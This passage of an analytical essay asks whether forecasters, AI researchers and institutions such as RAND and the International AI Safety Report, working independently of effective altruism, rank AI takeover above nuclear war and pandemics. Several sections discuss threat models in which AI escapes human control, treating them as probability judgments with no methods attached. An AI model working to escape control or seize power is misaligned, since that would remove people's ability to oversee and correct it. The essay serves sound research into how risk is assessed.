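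So the presence of AI among the six is weak evidence that RAND thought it one of the six greatest dangers. It could hardly have left the subject out. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, the publisher's page for the study, describes a summary of what researchers know, with estimates of likelihood "where feasible". The study itself, by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, gives no overall ranking. The team compared the six like this:

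| Danger | Likelihood | Next decade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Increasing, by an unknown amount | Little evidence and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Increasing | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Increasing | Good for near-term temperatures |
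| Pandemics | No single figure | Increasing | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones |
| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Constant | Clear that they happen, less clear when and where |
| Large asteroids | About once in 10 million years | Constant or decreasing | Good geological and astronomical records |

The law called for an assessment of the next thirty years. At those rates, the chance over that period is about 1 in 500 for a supereruption and about 1 in 330,000 for a large asteroid impact. Willis and colleagues thought the chance of catastrophe from the other four dangers could not be reliably estimated. The evidence was weakest for AI, the only danger for which they listed no way to respond or recover, because nobody knows what the disaster would look like.

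They did distinguish AI from the other risks, writing that it has no physical effect of its own and works "like pouring gas on a fire", speeding up dangers that people already create. For example, it might give a nuclear commander a false warning of attack or help someone design a pathogen. Yet they found too little evidence to conclude that these effects would lead to a global catastrophe within thirty years. That finding fits poorly with their summary, which begins by saying that AI amplifies catastrophic risks.

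They were blunter about AI takeover, calling its likelihood over a century unknowable and seeing "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within thirty years. They asked what a very capable AI would have to do to cause a catastrophe, and judged that the scenarios were still thought experiments. This is a fair complaint about vague stories, but other risks in the table would also do badly on the same test. No nuclear war has ever come close to causing extinction, yet the team allowed that ecological damage from one might cause it, partly because physicists could model the smoke.

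The findings are also two years old, and AI systems have become far more capable since. RAND's researchers now write about loss of control more readily. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) listed it with cyberattacks and biological weapons as a reason for consulting 24 experts on which laws and policies would help. RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* features a September 2026 paper on US strategy for artificial superintelligence. But RAND has no single view. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, written by a RAND employee for Scientific American, treats pandemics and nuclear war as more real than "AI doom".

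### Where effective altruism got in

The team thanked RAND's president, Jason Matheny, for advice. Matheny once worked at Bostrom's institute and in 2007 published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. Open Philanthropy has given RAND money to spend as Matheny chooses, starting with $5.5 million in April 2023. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October.

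More grants followed those two, including $14 million from Open Philanthropy for biosecurity. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists $6 million in August 2024 under *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* and $2.5 million under *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

Open Philanthropy's grants to the three American institutions include $655,000 for the Federation of American Scientists, made up of $175,000 for *Federation of American Scientists — International Science Advisory Body for Biosecurity* and $480,000 for a fellowship.

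| Recipient | Subject | Grants | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Biosecurity | 5 | 25.0 |
| RAND | Biosecurity | 1 | 14.0 |
| RAND | AI and technology policy | 4 | 24.5 |
| Federation of American Scientists | Biosecurity | 2 | 0.7 |

The list is incomplete, since RAND received at least one more grant in July 2024. Of the money listed, about 62 percent was for biology and 38 percent for AI and technology policy, and RAND received all the AI money. By contrast, AI received 84 percent of Coefficient Giving's combined spending on AI and biology in 2025. Effective altruists' grants to older institutions mostly paid for more of what those institutions could already do well.

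The RAND assessment does not fit easily with the view that funders dictate conclusions. When it came out in 2024, RAND had already received its first $16 million from effective altruist funders and was led by a former colleague of Bostrom's. But Homeland Security paid for this study, which dismissed the scenario that effective altruists fear most. The funding more easily explains RAND's later shift towards superintelligence, though improvements in AI models could also explain it.

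The vocabulary of existential-risk research has spread further than effective altruist funding. Congress defined both "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" in the 2022 law, and Willis and colleagues credit Bostrom with setting off the growth in academic research on existential risk. The United Nations' disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council commissioned an introduction to the subject, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, from two researchers at CSER, Sundaram and Mani (2025), to help prepare a briefing note on hazards. An official document on existential risk may therefore draw a good deal on ideas from Cambridge or Oxford even if no effective altruist paid for it.

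### Founder effects among the outsiders

In their own publications, the Bulletin, the Global Challenges Foundation and NTI treat AI as worsening nuclear, biological and military dangers. RAND did the same in 2024, after considering an AI takeover and setting it aside. The Federation examined takeover in depth only in its work with the Future of Life Institute.

We would expect that if AI takeover were a poorly supported idea, but also if the people making these judgments were trained to think about weapons. A specialist in nuclear command will notice how AI could corrupt a warning system, and may have no professional reason to ask whether an AI could have goals. These institutions also ask different questions from longtermists. RAND's thirty-year limit excludes much of what worries longtermists, and the Global Challenges Foundation asks what could threaten "a large part of humanity", so a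 disaster doesn't have to be permanent to count.

The five institutions' rankings aren't independent either. The Bulletin and the Federation share a founding generation and publish together, so their agreement about nuclear weapons counts for little more than one opinion. Turner and Nunn founded NTI to work on the same danger. The Global Challenges Foundation puts environmental risks first, as its founder, Szombatfalvy, did. By Barnett's test, anyone who knew the founders could have guessed most of these rankings.

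The Bulletin's record on climate change is more revealing, because its board was slow to go beyond its founders' concerns. Governments set up the UN's scientific panel on climate change in 1988, but the board didn't count the danger in setting the Clock until 2007, when the evidence was already overwhelming. If the board took that long over a well-documented threat, it could easily be late on AI takeover too, so its silence on the subject is only weak evidence that the danger is small.

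## Do AI scientists and forecasters from outside the movement agree?

They partly agree. Skilled forecasters with few ties to effective altruism have ranked AI first as a cause of human extinction by 2100, but behind nuclear war as a cause of mass death. At least half of the AI researchers who answered a large survey gave AI a 5 percent chance or more of ending or permanently disempowering humanity, though they weren't asked to rank AI against nuclear war or pandemics. Individuals' views are useful evidence here because there are thousands of individuals and only a handful of institutes, but many of these people had already come across the movement's arguments.

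### A tournament for specialists and generalists

The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament asked all participants the same carefully defined questions about several risks, whereas most earlier estimates came from different people using different definitions.

The tournament's 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier contests on questions that usually resolved within two years, such as who would win a foreign election. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading what other teams had written. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time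 to reward the forecasters for accuracy, so on the long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers.

A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. "Extinction" included any fall in the population below 5,000. The table shows median forecasts. Those for AI come from a summary that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, and those for nuclear weapons come from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. In the expert rows, AI experts made the AI forecasts and nuclear experts made the nuclear ones.

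| Forecasters | By | Catastrophe, AI | Catastrophe, nuclear | Extinction, AI | Extinction, nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Superforecasters | 2050 | 0.73% | 1.83% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Superforecasters | 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Experts on each risk | 2030 | 0.35% | 1% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Experts on each risk | 2050 | 5% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 0.12% |
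| Experts on each risk | 2100 | 12% | 8% | 3% | 0.55% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. The "different questions" explanation predicts this switch, and the forecasters' backgrounds can't explain it, because the same people answered both questions. Dividing the median extinction estimate by the median catastrophe estimate suggests they thought roughly one AI catastrophe in six would leave almost nobody alive, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54. Forecasters pointed out that a nuclear war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic, which are unlikely targets.

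The ranking also depends on the date. For extinction by 2030, superforecasters rated the risk from nuclear weapons ten times as high as the risk from AI, and AI did not overtake nuclear weapons until their forecasts for 2050. An arms-control group that plans a few years ahead could accept every number in the table and still put nuclear war first on both counts.

Superforecasters ranked AI first among extinction risks, nuclear weapons second and biological risk third. Ord also put AI first, but he ranked engineered pandemics second and thought them over thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. The superforecasters thought extinction from nuclear weapons about seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen. This disagreement suggests that they didn't simply copy Ord's estimates. However, the material that came with the questions mentioned his 10 percent estimate for AI, and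 one participant suspected that many people had treated 10 percent as the highest answer they could respectably give.

The experts' figures are harder to use. They are higher for AI than for nuclear weapons on both catastrophe and extinction by 2100, but the AI figures come from 30 AI experts and the nuclear figures from only 13 nuclear experts. Experts from other fields gave nuclear catastrophe the same 8 percent as the nuclear experts, but their figure for nuclear extinction was only about a third as high. If specialists generally see more danger in their own subject, some of AI's lead could come from comparing AI experts with nuclear experts.

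### How many of them were effective altruists?

About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended an effective-altruist meetup, according to figures from the tournament report quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a critique of such surveys, reports that 44 percent of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk.

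The recruitment method explains these numbers. The organisers advertised, wrote to academic departments and laboratories, and approached organisations that work on existential risk. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that eight of the 14 biology experts were graduate students. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, called the experts a "convenience sample" in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He accepted that they were closer to effective altruism, and perhaps younger, than the people most of us would call experts.

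The institute's summaries divide the forecasts by expertise, not by involvement in the movement. But there is a limit to how much the movement's members could have affected the superforecasters' median, because they made up only nine percent of the 89 superforecasters, or eight people. Even if those eight gave the highest forecasts of extinction from AI, removing them would move the median to about the 46th percentile of the original list, which is unlikely to close the fivefold gap between AI and nuclear weapons.

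Removing people who had been to a meetup could change the AI experts' result a lot. If 12 of the 29 experts had been to one and gave the 12 highest answers, the median without them would be the ninth-lowest of the original 29 answers. So the experts' 3 percent is weak evidence of what AI specialists outside the movement believe, while the superforecasters' ranking probably doesn't depend on members of the movement.

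Meetup attendance is a crude measure of influence, since people can also be influenced by reading Bostrom. The superforecasters were also self-selected. Karger recalled that three people turned down the invitation because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks too small to be worth forecasting. Those who accepted may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that the people most worried about AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range AI forecasts would be. This may hint that they were insular, since people who mostly discuss the subject with one another could easily make this mistake, but people of all kinds tend to overestimate how many others share their views.

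### Where they would put the money

The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The organisers then asked them to allocate $50 billion as if nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear war and put AI second.

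A likely reason is that the superforecasters thought AI was underfunded in 2022. Their portfolio favoured AI at the margin even though they thought nuclear war was the more likely catastrophe, much as Berger set nuclear weapons aside in 2014 because other philanthropists already paid for that work. Few of the superforecasters had any connection with the movement, so people outside it seem to accept this part of effective altruists' reasoning. The argument depends on how much others are spending, and spending on AI safety has grown enormously since 2022.

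### Four months of argument

Neither side changed the other's views much, despite prizes for persuasive arguments. People who gave high forecasts for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and biological risks, so some of the disagreement seems to be about how fragile the world is in general. A pessimist can rank the risks in the same order as an optimist while giving much higher numbers.

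In spring 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. The organisers asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which was paying for the project, and others in the effective-altruist community to recommend people who could argue the worried side well. The median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 25 percent in the worried group and 0.1 percent among the sceptics.

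The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 30. By the end, the two groups understood each other's arguments well, but their views had hardly converged. Even learning the answer to the short-term question that mattered most to both groups would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap by 2030.

The two groups agreed much more about the long run. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40 percent chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. Most of the sceptics expected the danger later, so outsiders who rank AI low may disagree more about timing than about whether AI can escape control.

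AI has since progressed faster than the tournament's forecasters expected, which bears on the shared-evidence explanation. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. Language models had done much better on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than participants predicted, and superforecasters had underestimated them most, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. If superforecasters were sceptical partly because they expected slow progress, they should now be more worried. But Karger found that people who expected faster progress in the short run weren't much more worried about the long run, so the increase in worry may be small.

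In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced a newer panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about how fast. A February 2026 round covered when AI would become better than people at forecasting, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The panel concentrates on AI, so it is a poor way to find out whether its members would put AI above nuclear war.

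### Thousands of AI researchers

Katja Grace, who had interviewed Irlam for MIRI in 2014, worked with colleagues in 2023 to survey 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15 percent of the people they contacted replied. In one version of a survey question, they asked how likely advances in AI were to cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

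*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among the 1,321 people who answered that version. A minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more.

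Nobody knows how the 85 percent who didn't reply would have answered. Self-selection can change the result a lot. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, the audience's median answer to a similar question was about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among the researchers. The researchers were far less self-selected, and many had careers that depended on AI going well, so their median is notable.

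The survey shares some of the movement's origins, though most of its respondents don't. Its wording overlaps with much of Bostrom's definition of existential risk, and one of its predecessors came from his institute. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, sent four groups of experts a questionnaire asking when they expected machines to match human abilities and what risks they foresaw. Without such surveys, many AI researchers might never have estimated the probability of extinction, but the estimates are still their own, and respondents were free to answer zero.

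The larger problem is that the survey covers only AI. A researcher who puts the risk from AI at 5 percent might put the risk from nuclear war at 1 percent or 10 percent. Surveys in biology have the same limitation and are much smaller. In a 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues, 13 biosecurity experts were seriously concerned about engineered pathogens but slightly more worried about natural ones. These surveys can show that specialists take a danger seriously, but only people who have thought about several dangers can put one of them first, and those people mostly work in the field that Bostrom founded.

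Researchers still use the 2023 survey as their benchmark. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared it with the answers that 241 language models from 33 developers gave to the same question. The models' agreement is an extreme case of dependent opinion, because they learned from much of the same text, probably including Ord's book and the survey itself. They therefore count for far fewer than 241 independent judges.

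### One sentence, many signatures

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to give priority to preventing human extinction from AI, alongside other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal by researchers at MIRI, cites the signatures as evidence of a broad consensus in the field.

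The sentence puts AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, whereas effective altruists rank it above them. Somebody who thought nuclear war ten times as dangerous as AI could have signed it. The organiser wasn't outside the movement, since Open Philanthropy had given the Center about five million dollars the year before. The signatures are most useful as evidence of what individuals think. The first two names on the list are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for the research on neural networks that made today's AI possible.

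Hinton left Google that May so he could speak freely about the dangers. By his own account, he had expected machines to surpass people in 30 to 50 years or more, and changed his mind while trying to design computers that used less power. He came to think that digital machines have an advantage over brains, because thousands of copies of one model can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned, while a person can only pass on knowledge slowly, in words. Bostrom had listed similar advantages of digital minds in *Superintelligence*, but Hinton seems to have reached this view through his own engineering work.

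Hinton had known about Bostrom's worries for years. According to a 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, the two talked at a Royal Society meeting, where Hinton said he didn't expect the machines Bostrom feared before 2070. Eight years later he was campaigning about the danger. Progress in the technology moved him to act when the argument alone hadn't, as we would expect if shared evidence explains the agreement.

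Bengio has described a similar change on his website. He had known the arguments for years without taking them seriously enough, and after ChatGPT appeared he began to fear for the future of his children and grandchild. In 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 percent. But he had closer ties to the movement than Hinton. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave 2.4 million dollars for AI safety research at the Montreal institute he led, most of it for Bengio and his colleagues at the university there. One of his doctoral students, David Krueger, had long worried about extinction from AI.

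Hinton and Bengio had also signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015, which helped to change Open Philanthropy's mind. The letter was mild, and signing it committed them to little. Still, neither reached the subject entirely alone, since they had the arguments from Bostrom's circle and waited until their own knowledge of AI made those arguments seem urgent. By Goldman's standard their agreement is additional evidence, because they could judge one step in the argument, how quickly AI was improving, better than Bostrom could.

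LeCun knows the technology as well as Hinton and Bengio and also signed the 2015 letter, but he dismisses the idea that AI threatens human survival. Experts in neural networks disagree about the risk, and two famous researchers who changed their minds are easier to remember than those who heard the same arguments and did not.

### A report that governments commissioned

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is the nearest thing to an official scientific view. It grew out of the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain chose Bengio to chair the report, and more than thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of an expert panel to advise him. Over a hundred experts contributed.

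Bengio and the writers, not the governments, had the final say on the text. Of the two lead writers, Stephen Clare had worked at Founders Pledge and Carina Prunkl at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, both discussed earlier. The movement had spent a decade training people to write about the risks of advanced AI, so a government that wanted such a report would have found it hard to avoid those people.

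The report is nonetheless cautious about AI takeover. It treats loss of control as one of many dangers, alongside cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud and lost jobs. In its assessment, current systems lack the abilities they would need to escape human control but are improving at some of them, such as working for long periods without supervision. Experts disagree widely, according to the report, about how likely loss of control is. This assessment is close to Baum's 2024 conclusion about language models, and the report gives loss of control much more attention than the Bulletin's board does. Because its subject is AI, the report, like the survey of researchers, doesn't compare AI with nuclear war or pandemics.
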